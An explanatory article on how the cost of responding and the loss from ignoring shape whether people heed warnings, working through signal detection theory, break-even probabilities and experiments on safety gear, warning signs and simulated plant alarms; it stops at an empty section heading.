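# How the cost of responding and the penalty for ignoring affect whether people heed warnings

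## When a warning is worth heeding

A warning is a signal that a danger may be present. Examples include smoke alarms, storm forecasts, collision alerts in cars, alarms on intensive-care monitors and labels on cigarette packets. Almost none of them is right every time. People therefore have to decide whether to give up money, time, effort or opportunities to act on a warning, or risk a larger loss by ignoring it, without knowing whether the danger is real.

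Meteorologists have analysed the choice of whether to act on a warning since the 1920s, and psychologists since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, researchers set a price for acting and a penalty for failing to act, then compare what people do with what would have earned them the most. When the price or penalty changes, people usually adjust their behaviour in the right direction, but too little. It is less clear whether people respond the same way to warnings about advanced artificial intelligence, where some proposed remedies, such as regulation or a pause in development, are expensive.

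### Four outcomes and a rule

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes four outcomes. Acting when the danger is real is a hit, acting when it is not is a false alarm, failing to act when the danger is real is a miss, and not acting when there is no danger is a correct rejection. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, call the values of these four outcomes the payoff matrix.

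In the simplest case, deciding whether to heed a warning involves two amounts. The response cost, C, is what a person gives up by acting, whether or not the danger is real. The loss, L, is what the person loses if the danger is real and they did not act.

| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts | Hit: −C | False alarm: −C |
| Person does not act | Miss: −L | Correct rejection: 0 |

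A hit still costs C. A family that boards up its windows has spent the afternoon on it whether or not the storm arrives.

Now suppose an alarm sounds. The chance that it is true is its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the system's alarms that are true. Botzer and colleagues write the rule for answering it as a comparison of expected values, meaning averages weighted by probability. Acting is better when

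PPV × V(hit) + (1 − PPV) × V(false alarm) > PPV × V(miss) + (1 − PPV) × V(correct rejection)

where V is the value of each outcome. With the numbers from the table, the left side is −C, because acting costs the same either way, and the right side is −PPV × L. So acting is better when PPV × L is greater than C, or

PPV > C / L

The ratio C/L is the break-even probability. Above it, acting is worth the cost.

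Suppose responding to an alarm costs 10 (C) and ignoring a true one costs 100 (L), so the break-even probability is 10%. If 15 out of 100 alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them spends 1,000, while a person who ignores them all loses 100 on each true alarm, or 1,500 in total. Always responding therefore saves 500, even though 85 of the alarms are false.

A device's PPV depends on how common danger is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 occasions are dangerous. The alarm sounds on 18 of those 20 and on 102 of the 980 safe ones, so 18 of its 120 alarms are true, which gives the 15% PPV in the example. Where danger is half as common, the same device gives 9 true alarms and about 103 false ones per 1,000 occasions. Its PPV falls to 8%, below break-even, so a person with the same costs should now ignore the alarm.

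The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings. In signal detection theory, it is the share of safe occasions on which the alarm sounds, about 10% in this example. In Roulston and Smith's (2004) paper on weather warnings, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, it is the share of alarms that are false, 85% in this example.

### When acting only partly helps

Acting on a warning may prevent only part of the loss, as when sandbags keep out some of the water. If acting prevents a fraction e of the loss, a person who acts pays C and still expects to lose PPV × (1 − e) × L. Acting is then better when PPV × e × L exceeds C, so the break-even probability rises from C/L to C/(eL).

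In the example, a remedy that prevents half the loss has a break-even probability of 20%, so the alarm that is true 15% of the time is no longer worth answering. The remedy would have to prevent more than two thirds of the loss to justify responding to that alarm. A remedy that prevents less than a tenth of the loss costs more than it saves even when the danger is certain.

Randolph Nesse, who works on evolutionary medicine at Arizona State University, gave a more general version in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). "Nesse's First Law" says that a defence is worthwhile when its cost is less than the reduction in expected harm. Doubts about a remedy therefore matter as much as doubts about the danger. Two people can agree on C, L and the PPV but disagree about a warning because one of them thinks the recommended action would not do much.

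### The smoke detector principle

Engineers deliberately make smoke alarms oversensitive. Johnson and colleagues (2013) use them to illustrate what they call error management, the idea that when one kind of error does more harm than the other and nobody knows the probabilities precisely, it can be a good strategy to lean towards the less harmful error.

Nesse applies the idea to the body's defences, such as vomiting, coughing and panic. Nesse's *The smoke detector principle* (2018) describes an animal that hears a noise a lion might have made. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), also by Nesse, gives a more extreme case, in which fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and the harm from an unprotected attack is equivalent to 300,000.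 At the threshold, now a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, 999 of every 1,000 flights are false alarms. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls not believing the calculations at first.

These percentages are the maximum share of false alarms. An animal that runs at a 1% chance of a lion also runs at a 60% chance, and those flights are mostly justified. Nesse's conclusion from the lion example, that 99% of responses will be false alarms, is therefore true only of responses to the faintest noise worth fleeing. Roulston and Smith calculate that if every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and a forecaster warns whenever the chance exceeds 10%, 45% of the warnings are false, compared with a maximum of 90%. When danger is rare, weak cues usually far outnumber strong ones, which brings the share of false alarms closer to the maximum.

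Roulston and Smith also apply this calculation to Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 give up $60, and a wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The break-even probability is again 10%, so the villagers could reasonably have tolerated up to nine false calls in ten. In the fable they stop coming after two or three false calls, which is very little evidence, since a lookout whose calls are true 10% of the time has a 73% chance of being wrong three times in a row. The villagers' decision can be defended on the grounds that the boy was lying. Calls made for fun have a PPV near zero, so they are not worth answering.

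This argument depends on the cost of acting being low. If C rises from 10 to 60 while L stays at 100, the break-even probability rises to 60%, and an alarm that is right half the time is no longer worth heeding. False alarms that are tolerable in a smoke detector are therefore a serious objection to a system that shuts down a factory or evacuates a city.

### Where to set the threshold

A yes-or-no alarm is usually based on evidence that comes in degrees, such as the density of smoke or the loudness of a noise. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In the paper's made-up figures, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes. A reading of 25 could come from either, so the doctor needs a threshold, a strength of evidence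 at which to act.

No threshold eliminates both errors while the two ranges overlap. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. Suppose following up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is above 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might find 95 of the cancers but wrongly flag 50 of the healthy women. The test is no more accurate at the lower threshold, and which threshold is better depends on the costs of missed cancers and unnecessary follow-ups.

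Theorists usually express a threshold as a likelihood ratio, written β. It is the number of times more likely that strength of evidence is when the danger is real than when it is not. At β = 1 the evidence favours neither possibility, and this is the neutral threshold. Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, writing in 1954, with the formula for the best setting:

optimal β = [P(no danger) / P(danger)] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

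The first factor is the odds against danger before any evidence comes in. The second is the payoff ratio, which is what a person gains by being right when there is no danger divided by what they gain by being right when there is danger. With the simple payoff matrix, this ratio equals C/(L − C), or C/(eL − C) if the response is only partly effective.

In the earlier example, C = 10, L = 100 and danger is present on 2% of occasions. The odds against danger are 49 to 1 and the payoff ratio is 10/90, so the optimal β is about 5.4. This means a person should act once the evidence is about 5.4 times more likely under danger than under safety. Evidence of exactly that strength raises the probability of danger from 2% to 10%, which is C/L. The threshold formula therefore leads to the same decision as the break-even rule, but it applies to the strength of the evidence rather than the resulting probability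 of danger.

The formula assumes that each decision stands alone. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that must keep eating to survive and uses up reserves each time it flees. If predators are common and will stay common, fleeing only postpones the risk and leaves the animal hungrier when it next faces that risk. In this model, more danger calls for a higher threshold for fleeing, the reverse of the standard result. The reversal disappears if fleeing does not use up reserves. The standard formula therefore fits an experiment that scores each alarm separately, but it may not fit a town that has used up its savings on three evacuations.

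### Two meanings of "conservative"

In ordinary speech, a conservative safety engineer is one who is cautious about danger and acts on slight evidence. The word describes a direction, towards more action. (Signal detection theorists sometimes use it for the opposite direction. For Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, a conservative responder is one who wants strong evidence before saying yes.)

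Research on payoffs mostly uses "conservatism" in a different sense. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, define it as placing the threshold somewhere between neutral and optimal, which means the person has moved it in the right direction, but not far enough. Botzer and colleagues call this "sluggish beta"; a plainer name is partial adjustment.

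The effect of partial adjustment can go in either direction, as two cases with the same costs show. In both, C is still 10 and L is still 100, and a person moves only half the required distance from neutral on a logarithmic scale.

| | Danger present half the time | Danger present 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal β | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| β after half the adjustment | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| Person acts when the chance of danger exceeds | 25% | 4.5% |
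| Acting is worthwhile above | 10% | 10% |
| Result | Under-response | Over-response |

The person in the left column ignores a 15% chance of danger that is worth acting on, while the person in the right column acts on a 5% chance that is not. Both make the same mistake of not adjusting far enough, though an observer who saw only one column might think the person was reckless or timid.

The experiments mostly show conservatism in this second sense. In one that Locke and Robinson reanalysed, a correct answer to one musical tone earned four times as much as a correct answer to another. Participants without symptoms of anxiety or depression moved their thresholds about a third of the way to the optimum. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, with about 200 people in each of five conditions, thresholds shifted in every condition but fell short of the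 reward-maximizing point.

Researchers disagree about why people adjust too little. People may misjudge how common each possibility is. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, observers adjusted too little both when they chose between two categories and when they set the threshold themselves, but the shortfall was larger when they chose between categories. Misjudged frequencies should have produced about the same shortfall in both tasks. The difference fits better with a poor decision rule such as probability matching, or choosing each option about as often as it is correct. In the worked example, a probability matcher would answer 15 of every 100 alarms without knowing which were real, and would lose 1,425 on average, compared with 1,000 for answering every alarm.

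### Why low compliance proves little by itself

Compliance means taking the action that a warning calls for. It is easy to measure, but a low rate does not necessarily mean that people are careless. If an alarm has a PPV of 5% and the break-even probability is 10%, the right rate of compliance is zero, and a rate of 30% is too high.

Costs also differ from person to person. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, sort people who see a product warning into four groups, according to whether they stop using the product and whether they would be better off stopping. Some who keep using it are making a mistake, while others get enough from it to justify the risk. Some who stop are also making a mistake. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a person who reads that some seafood contains mercury and gives up fish altogether, losing its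 health benefits.

Suppose 100 households receive a flood warning that has a 15% chance of being true. Forty of them can leave easily and have a break-even probability below 15%. The other 60 have livestock, a sick relative or no car, and a break-even probability above 15%. If only the first 40 leave, compliance is 40% and every household has chosen correctly. If 40 of the other 60 leave instead, compliance is still 40%, but 80 households have chosen wrongly, because the first 40 should have left and the 40 that did leave should have stayed.

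Before calling a response too weak, a researcher has to know the chance of danger, the cost of acting, the potential loss and how much of that loss acting would prevent. An experimenter can set all four in advance, but in a real flood people have to estimate them, so two neighbours with different estimates may respond differently to the same warning without either being careless.

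## Safety gear and broken doors: effort as the cost of compliance

In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers who study signs and product labels varied how far people had to walk to reach another door or a pair of safety goggles, then counted how many complied with the warning. Their experiments show how strongly effort affects compliance, but they can't show how strongly it should, because the researchers didn't control the size or probability of the potential loss.

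### A sign on a door

In the late 1980s the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues put a sign on a door warning that the door was broken and could injure someone. People could instead use another door, which was either close by or some distance away. According to *Human Factors in Product Recall Planning* (Arndt, Ayres and colleagues, 2001), the sign had almost no effect unless the other door was only several feet away.

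Godfrey and colleagues found much the same in a field study that Sattler, Lippy and Jordan (1997) describe in *Hazard Communication*, a review for the US workplace safety agency. They put warning notices on two sets of doors, a drinking fountain, a photocopier and a payphone. Most people did not use the copier or the phone. A small warning on the fountain did not work, but most people stopped drinking from it once a larger, more forceful one was added. People ignored the warnings on the doors unless there was a convenient alternative exit.

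Even a plain sign changes what people do when the alternative is very close. Shaver and Braun watched 4,620 people approach a building where scaffolding stood in front of three adjoining doors, with a sign asking them to use the centre one. Complying took a step or two sideways. More people avoided the hazardous doors when the sign was up, according to *Safety Signs & Labels* (Young, Frantz and colleagues, 2002). Black text on white worked as well as a version with a colour panel, a symbol and the word "caution".

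What people lose by ignoring a warning matters as well as the effort of complying. Arndt and colleagues note that people mostly obey out-of-order signs and credible notices about wet floors, where ignoring the notice is likely to have immediate consequences. But campaigns for seat belts and motorcycle helmets largely failed until governments made wearing them compulsory and enforced the law. A fine gives people a reason to wear a seat belt even if they think a crash is very unlikely.

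### Masks, gloves and goggles

In laboratory studies reported in 1988 and 1989, Wogalter, Allison and McKenna had participants do a chemistry task whose instructions included a warning to wear a mask and gloves. Some participants could get the equipment easily, while others had to go to more trouble.

Dingus and colleagues (1991) disguised a similar test as market research. They asked 318 university students to assess a "new" cleaning product whose label called for rubber gloves. Some students received gloves with the product, and the rest had to find their own.

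The same researchers also studied racquetball, in which players risk eye injuries. They observed 920 players at two universities and varied the effort needed to get protective eyewear, which was just outside the door, at a checkout booth 60 feet away, or not available on site. Hathaway and Dingus (1992) followed this with a study of 420 players at a large university, 339 of them men, with each player in only one condition. They provided eyewear to some players and not to others, and they also varied the warning. Players saw no new sign, a sign in the standard American format, or that sign with added facts about how often players injure their eyes and how badly.

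Sattler and colleagues give these compliance rates:

| Task and equipment | Harder to get | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry task, mask and gloves | 17% | 73% |
| Cleaning product, rubber gloves | 25% | 87–88% |
| Racquetball, protective eyewear | 0% | 60% |

The racquetball row needs care because it gives one pair of figures for two studies. For the 1992 study, Young and colleagues report that 10% of players wore eyewear whether the sign was plain or in the standard format. The university already had plain signs near the courts recommending eyeguards, and Hathaway and Dingus concluded that their new warning did no better than no warning. If 10% wore eyewear with or without the new sign, the 0% may be the gain from the sign.

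The "harder to get" column also mixes very different amounts of effort. A racquetball player who arrives without goggles and finds none on site can comply only by giving up the game or going to buy a pair, a much larger sacrifice than fetching a mask. The booth 60 feet away is a better test of a small effort. Arndt and colleagues say that signs increased goggle use only when the goggles were right next to the courts.

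Dingus, Wreggit and Hathaway (1993) later gave 224 adults a spray cleaner to use for a week, supplying gloves and a mask to some but not others. They also varied the wording of the label and whether people had to handle it before they could spray. Warnings increased the use of gloves only when gloves came with the bottle. Hunn and colleagues (1992) found that the cost of complying had a larger effect than either the content of the warning or the need to handle it.

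Hathaway and Dingus found that facts about eye injuries added to the benefit of having eyewear at hand. But Arndt and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that describing the severity of a possible injury generally changes people's ratings of risk, not their behaviour. The two findings are compatible if complying takes most people much more effort than they think the protection is worth. Frightening facts would then make little difference until complying became easier.

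### What the pooled studies add

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, offer little evidence about effort. Purmehdi (2016), in *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives*, assembled 243 effect sizes from 66 papers on warning labels, more than three times as many as the largest earlier meta-analysis. Only four of the papers dealt with the cost of compliance, too few for their own category, so Purmehdi put them under "other contextual factors", which also included a study of product type.

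The pooled effect for this group was a correlation of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.47). A correlation of that size would result if 36% of people complied when the cost was high and 64% when it was low. The effect is about as large as those of a label's wording (0.25) and its position on the product (0.32), which seems to contradict Hunn's finding that cost matters more than content.

The individual experiments suggest a much larger effect than Purmehdi's estimate of 0.28. Assuming groups of equal size, the rates in the table correspond to correlations of about 0.56 to 0.65. Part of the gap may arise because Purmehdi's estimate adjusts for the type of study and includes some comparisons between low and medium cost. The estimate also pools only six effect sizes from 651 people, so it cannot include all of the first racquetball study, which had 920 players. Hathaway and Dingus (1992)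 is not among its four papers either. The estimate is therefore weak evidence against a large effect of effort.

Another comparison in the meta-analysis covers far more studies but addresses cost only indirectly. Some labels ask people to use a product safely, for instance by wearing gloves, while others, such as those on cigarettes and alcohol, ask them to cut down or stop. Purmehdi expected the second kind to do worse because consumers see giving something up as more costly. The two kinds had almost the same effect on what people thought about the risk, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.22, but the effect on behaviour was 0.39 for safe use and 0.18 for cutting down or stopping.

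We would expect this if cost starts to matter after people have accepted that a danger exists. But smoking differs from using a spray cleaner in other ways too. Purmehdi points out that a chemical burn is immediate while cancer is distant and uncertain, and that a label against smoking also implies criticism of the smoker. Addiction also makes it harder to quit.

### When someone else puts on the mask

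McKenna (1988) also used the chemistry task in *Warning compliance*, an undergraduate thesis that Wogalter supervised. Participants worked in the presence of another person who either followed the warning or ignored it. Fewer participants complied when doing so took more effort. At both levels of effort, compliance rose when the other person followed the warning and fell when that person ignored it.

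Purmehdi estimates the pooled effect of social influence at 0.33. The confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 0.58) because the estimate is based on five effect sizes and 358 people.

It is not obvious why the other person's example matters this much, since it changes neither the distance to the mask nor the danger of the chemicals. Participants may have taken the other person's behaviour as evidence about the danger, though someone who has only read the same instructions knows little more than they do. They may have disliked being the only one in a mask, or the only one without. In that case embarrassment is part of the response cost, and the example changes that cost. The example may also have reminded them of the warning.

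Whichever explanation is right, effort could reduce compliance in two ways. If a mask is a nuisance to fetch, fewer people wear one, and people who arrive later may skip theirs because they see others working without one.

Magurno and Wogalter (1994) put participants in a chemistry task under stress by combining time pressure with evaluation by another person, and compliance fell. Because they applied the two together, either could have caused the drop. Time pressure alone would be enough to explain it, since people in a hurry have less time to stop and put on gloves.

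### Does a short walk deter people too much?

None of these experiments included a break-even probability, so we can't tell whether the fall in compliance from 73% to 17% was a sensible response to the added effort or a large overreaction, or whether the 73% were right to comply.

Visual Expert, a consultant's website, objects that subjects in warning research bear no costs, whereas heeding a warning in ordinary life usually means extra effort or a worse result. That objection does not apply to the experiments described here, which do impose a cost. It is less clear that subjects in a laboratory believe they have much to lose by ignoring a warning. A student could reasonably assume that a university would not hand out anything very dangerous, and could skip the mask for that reason.

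The racquetball players offer a better clue, because they faced a real risk that was the same wherever the goggles were. If a player who is choosing well would wear goggles left at the court door but would not walk 60 feet for them, the protection must outweigh the discomfort of wearing them, but not by enough to justify the walk.

Walking 60 feet and back takes about half a minute. Suppose, for illustration, that a player's time is worth $20 an hour and that the player would pay $10,000 to avoid an eye injury. The walk then costs 17 cents of time, so it is worth taking if the goggles reduce the risk of injury by just 1 in 60,000. Half a minute might change the decision for a few players, but it is hard to believe that it did so for a large share of them. Either the walk put people off more than half a minute should, or something besides effort changed when the goggles were farther away.

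Supplying safety gear probably does more than make compliance easier. Hunn and colleagues found that people thought a cleaning product was more dangerous when gloves came in the package. People also often need a reminder to wear gear, and goggles hanging by a door provide one.

In a study summarised by Young and colleagues, Smith-Jackson and Durak asked 37 people to mix what looked like hazardous chemicals. Goggles and gloves were on the table, and a warning sign was on the wall directly above it. None of the participants looked at the sign before starting, so they could not have decided that following it took too much effort. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to wear the gear, they gave average ratings of 69 out of 100 for a plain sign and 88 for one with an orange background and the word "warning". These ratings are a poor guide to what they did.

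Compliance rates can also overstate the effect of a warning. In Frantz and colleagues' study of filing cabinets, 14 of 84 people loaded the bottom drawer first, as the label instructed, but ten of them had not read any of the label.

Product recalls give some evidence from outside the laboratory. Arndt and colleagues describe a campaign that recovered only 13% of the potentially defective coffee makers. Many owners who kept theirs said they were unwilling to give up their only coffee maker. Most recalled coffee makers will not start a fire, so some of these owners may have been right to keep them. A survey of car owners found that people who responded to recall notices were no more likely to think the defect was serious than people who did not respond, so how seriously they took the danger does not explain who responded. Inconvenience might explain it, since recalls of consumer products did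 significantly better when the company offered to make the repair at the customer's home.

People can also be wrong about what complying would cost. McLean, DiLillo and colleagues surveyed 202 men and 62 women at a university recreation centre for *Predictors of Goggle Use among Racquetball Players* (2008). They found that 58% of the men and 77% of the women never wore goggles. Among those who never did, 44% of the men and 40% of the women said one reason was that they didn't want to spend money. The centre lent goggles for free, but only 35% of the men and 24% of the women surveyed knew that.

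Among the players who never wore goggles, 45% of the men and 48% of the women said they had never really thought about wearing them. Moving the goggles closer would help these players mainly by putting the goggles in sight.

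## Operators who lose points on one task by answering alarms on another

People who work with alarms usually have other work to do, such as flying an aircraft or running a process from a control room. Answering an alarm takes time from that work, whether or not the alarm is true. Researchers reproduce this in the laboratory by paying people for two tasks at once. The losses from answering and from not answering are then in the same units, unlike in the studies of masks and goggles, so researchers can work out which alarms were worth answering.

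### Slow answers to poor warnings

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) reported an early experiment of this kind in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. Participants did a tracking task, which typically means keeping a cursor on a moving target, while also responding to warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses. Turning to every warning immediately would hurt their tracking, but putting tracking first would delay their response to real danger.

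Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true. At middling to low proportions of true warnings, their response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Fast responses were more common when at least 39% of warnings were true, and slow ones were more common at 25%, the lowest proportion in the experiment. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties they had set.

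This is strong evidence against the idea that people generally fail to adapt to the cost of responding. Participants switched from slow to fast responses when the probability that a warning was true was somewhere between 25% and 39%, so they hurried even to some warnings that were more likely to be false than true, as the payoffs required. The two clusters also make sense, because fast and slow responses earn about the same near the break-even probability, and mixing them loses very few points.

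Getty and colleagues call their experiment preliminary. It varied the share of true warnings but used only one scheme of bonuses and penalties. Someone who ignored the stakes and always hurried to respond once about a third of warnings were true would have looked optimal in this experiment but done badly in one with different payoffs. To rule out that people follow such a fixed rule, researchers have to change the payoffs and keep the warnings the same.

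### Two points for each decision

For *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey had 56 people run a simulated chemical plant. In one task, participants ordered chemicals by subtracting the amount in stock from the amount required, and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. At the same time, containers of finished product passed a control station about every eight seconds. A red light meant that the alarm system had classed a container as faulty, and a green light meant that it had found no fault. Participants could repair the container or leave it alone, but could not check whether the light was right. Each correct decision earned 2 points and each wrong one lost 2.

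In all five groups, the alarm system showed red for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. Only the fault rate differed, ranging from about 5% to 81%, which raised the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. Participants learned how reliable their alarms were by practising on 100 containers, with a signal after each mistake. They received a basic €7 plus up to €8 more, and earned €13.10 in total on average.

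Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The participants' average age and the numbers of men and women are identical in both papers, so the two should count as one result.

Repairing a sound container loses 2 points, whereas leaving it alone earns 2, a difference of 4. Neglecting a faulty container instead of repairing it also makes a difference of 4 points. Because the two differences are equal, the best policy is to repair a container when the probability that it is faulty exceeds 50%.

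The time a repair takes slightly raises the break-even probability. Participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms sent about 75 correct orders in a 13-minute block, so a second of ordering was worth about 0.14 points. If a repair takes two seconds, participants lose about 0.3 points in orders, and the break-even probability rises to 54%. People should therefore have ignored every alarm in the 10% and 30% groups and answered every alarm in the 70% and 90% groups. In the 50% group, the choice made little difference to their scores.

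Participants answered more than 90% of alarms when the alarms were 70% or 90% reliable. At lower reliabilities, they answered, on average, roughly the same share of alarms as they believed to be true, which appears to be probability matching. In the 10% group, for example, they answered about 16% of alarms in the second block.

The individual results look rather different. Manzey and colleagues counted how many people ignored at least 90% of alarms, how many answered at least 90%, and how many did something in between. They report totals for the three least reliable systems together, and the sizes of the groups in their statistical tests give the split between them:

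| Alarms that were true | Best policy | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Answered nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore all | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | Ignore all | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | Almost no difference | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% | Answer all | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | Answer all | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the 10% group, one person who answered every alarm accounts for about half of the 16% average. The 30% group's average of around 31% looks like perfect matching only because it combines five people who ignored nearly every alarm, one who answered nearly every alarm, and five who answered 47% of alarms on average.

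Of the 23 people with alarms not worth answering, 12 found the best policy or came very close to it, and the other 11 over-responded. They lost an average of 3.2 points per alarm answered in the 10% group and 1.6 in the 30% group. A block in the 30% group contained about 47 alarms, and ignoring all of them would have earned about 38 points. A person who answered 47% of them gave up about 35 of those points.

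Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant to sit still while an alarm was showing and hoped to catch at least some of the real faults. But the red light was their only information, so they had to pick alarms at random. Participants did overestimate the reliability of the 10% system and underestimate that of the 70% and 90% systems, but the researchers then showed them the true figures, so misjudging the alarms does not explain their behavior.

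The 90% group made the opposite mistake with green lights. Faults were so common in this group that 59% of the containers with a green light were faulty, and the best policy was to repair everything. Only two of the ten participants repaired nearly all the green-lit containers in the second block. Most of the others kept trusting a green light at least some of the time. Repairing these containers gained only about 0.7 points each, before counting the time. Even so, the people who responded too often to poor alarms and those who responded too rarely after poor all-clears both gave the system's signal more weight than it deserved.

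Other experiments have found the same reluctance to disregard a bad alarm. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, and only about 10% answered all or none. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment. They found these especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information they were judging.

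### Whose loss counts

The best policy in the simulated plant depends on people losing as many points for answering a false alarm as for ignoring a true one, which is unusual for an alarm. If people had lost 40 points instead of 4 for neglecting a faulty container, the break-even probability would have fallen to about 9%, and only the person in the 10% group who answered nearly every alarm would have been close to the best policy.

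An operator's own payoffs may also differ from those of the employer or the public. A worwho earns a bonus for output and suffers little from a missed fault is better off ignoring most weak alarms, even if this harms the plant as a whole. Manzey and colleagues similarly call ignoring such alarms rational, "albeit not with respect to safety".

Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from operators in high-risk settings where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm and nobody can check whether an alarm is true. Operators would have binding orders to answer every alarm, however unreliable, as airline pilots normally do with the system that warns them of a collision with another aircraft. For alarms that are true more than half the time, they would automate the response, since people answer nearly all of those anyway. Automation suits a plant where a needless repair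 is cheap, but not necessarily one where the response would shut down production.

### Does trust explain it?

Wiczorek and Manzey tested whether the perceived reliability of alarms affects people's responses through trust, and found no sign that it does. Many researchers have assumed that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. Participants marked how much they trusted the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. Those who thought the alarms were more reliable answered more of them (a correlation of 0.65). Trust had weaker links with perceived reliability (0.30) and with the response rate (0.35).

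Trust ratings were also lowest for the system that was right half the time, and somewhat higher for the one that was wrong 90% of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey think people were rating how predictable the alarms were. A system that is nearly always wrong is quite predictable, so a person can "trust" it in that sense while ignoring all its alarms.

Other work gives more support to trust as an explanation, but only in some conditions. Chancey (2013), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics*, cautioned against assuming too strongly that trust is the main link between an alarm system's properties and people's responses. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had 88 people do a flight task alongside a signalling system that was either 90% or 60% reliable. Half were in a high-risk condition and half in a low-risk one.

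In the high-risk group, the rate of false alarms affected compliance partly through people's trust in the system's purpose. Chancey and Handley found no such indirect effect in the low-risk group. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), Chancey's dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that reliability changed compliance only among people whose system was prone to false alarms.

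These results are reasonably consistent with each other. Someone who stands to lose two points can decide by how often the alarm is right, as Wiczorek and Manzey's participants seem to have done. When more is at risk, people's response to an alarm may depend on both its track record and whether they believe the designers built the system to protect them.

### When people can check first

Most people who doubt an alarm can check it before responding, for example by looking out of the window or reading another instrument. A low-cost check can greatly change the best policy. In the opening example, responding cost 10, ignoring a true alarm cost 100, and an alarm with a PPV of 8% was not worth answering. Suppose a check costs 2 and shows for certain whether the alarm is true, so that the person responds only if it is. Over 100 such alarms, answering them all costs 1,000, ignoring them all costs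 800, and checking them all costs 280 (200 for the checks and 80 for the eight responses).

If a perfect check loses the operator K points, checking is better than ignoring the alarm when PPV × (L − C) is greater than K, and better than answering immediately when (1 − PPV) × C is greater than K. With these numbers, operators do best to ignore alarms that are true less than about 2% of the time, check those that are true between about 2% and 80% of the time, and answer the rest immediately.

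In a second experiment, with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms in the simulated plant. Participants could open a menu and inspect an image of the container, which showed for certain whether the container was faulty. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. The researchers expected people to check the 50% alarms most and to ignore most of the 10% alarms.

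Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% reliable alarms. Of the 32 people whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second block, and none ignored nearly all. In the first experiment, 12 of 23 people with the same alarms had done so. People with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions. They judged 98% of alarms correctly in the 10% group and 95% in the 30% group. The 70% group judged only 82% correctly, because people often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking.

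Manzey and colleagues call the checking of very unreliable alarms "over-checking" because it takes effort that people could have spent on orders. Going by points, people did over-check when 10% of alarms were true, but not when 30% were. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, people sent about 14 fewer correct orders per block than their counterparts in the first experiment, which lost them about 21 points. At 10%, a block contained about four true alarms, and catching them instead of ignoring them gained 16 points, so checking every alarm lost slightly more than it gained. At 30%, a block contained about 14 true alarms, and catching them gained 56 points, well over the 21 lost on orders.

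A clearer sign of bias is that participants treated equal risks differently. Trusting an alarm that is right 90% of the time without checking it carries a 10% chance of a mistake, and so does ignoring an alarm that is right 10% of the time. Participants lost the same number of points for either mistake. Yet they often accepted the risk of a needless repair and nearly always gave up points to avoid the same risk of a missed fault.

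Participants may have been adjusting to the payoffs of a real chemical plant rather than those of the experiment. They were told that they were running a chemical plant, and in a real one a missed fault is usually worse than a needless repair. Manzey and colleagues also suggest a more general preference for acting, in which people find it easier to forgive themselves for following a false alarm than for ignoring a true one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

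People also lose time when the alarm system misses problems. Participants checked almost none of the green lights when 2% were wrong, but about 40% when 7% were wrong. Operators who can rely on silence don't have to keep looking, which may be one reason designers can sometimes justify a system with many false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task.

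### Raising the cost of a check

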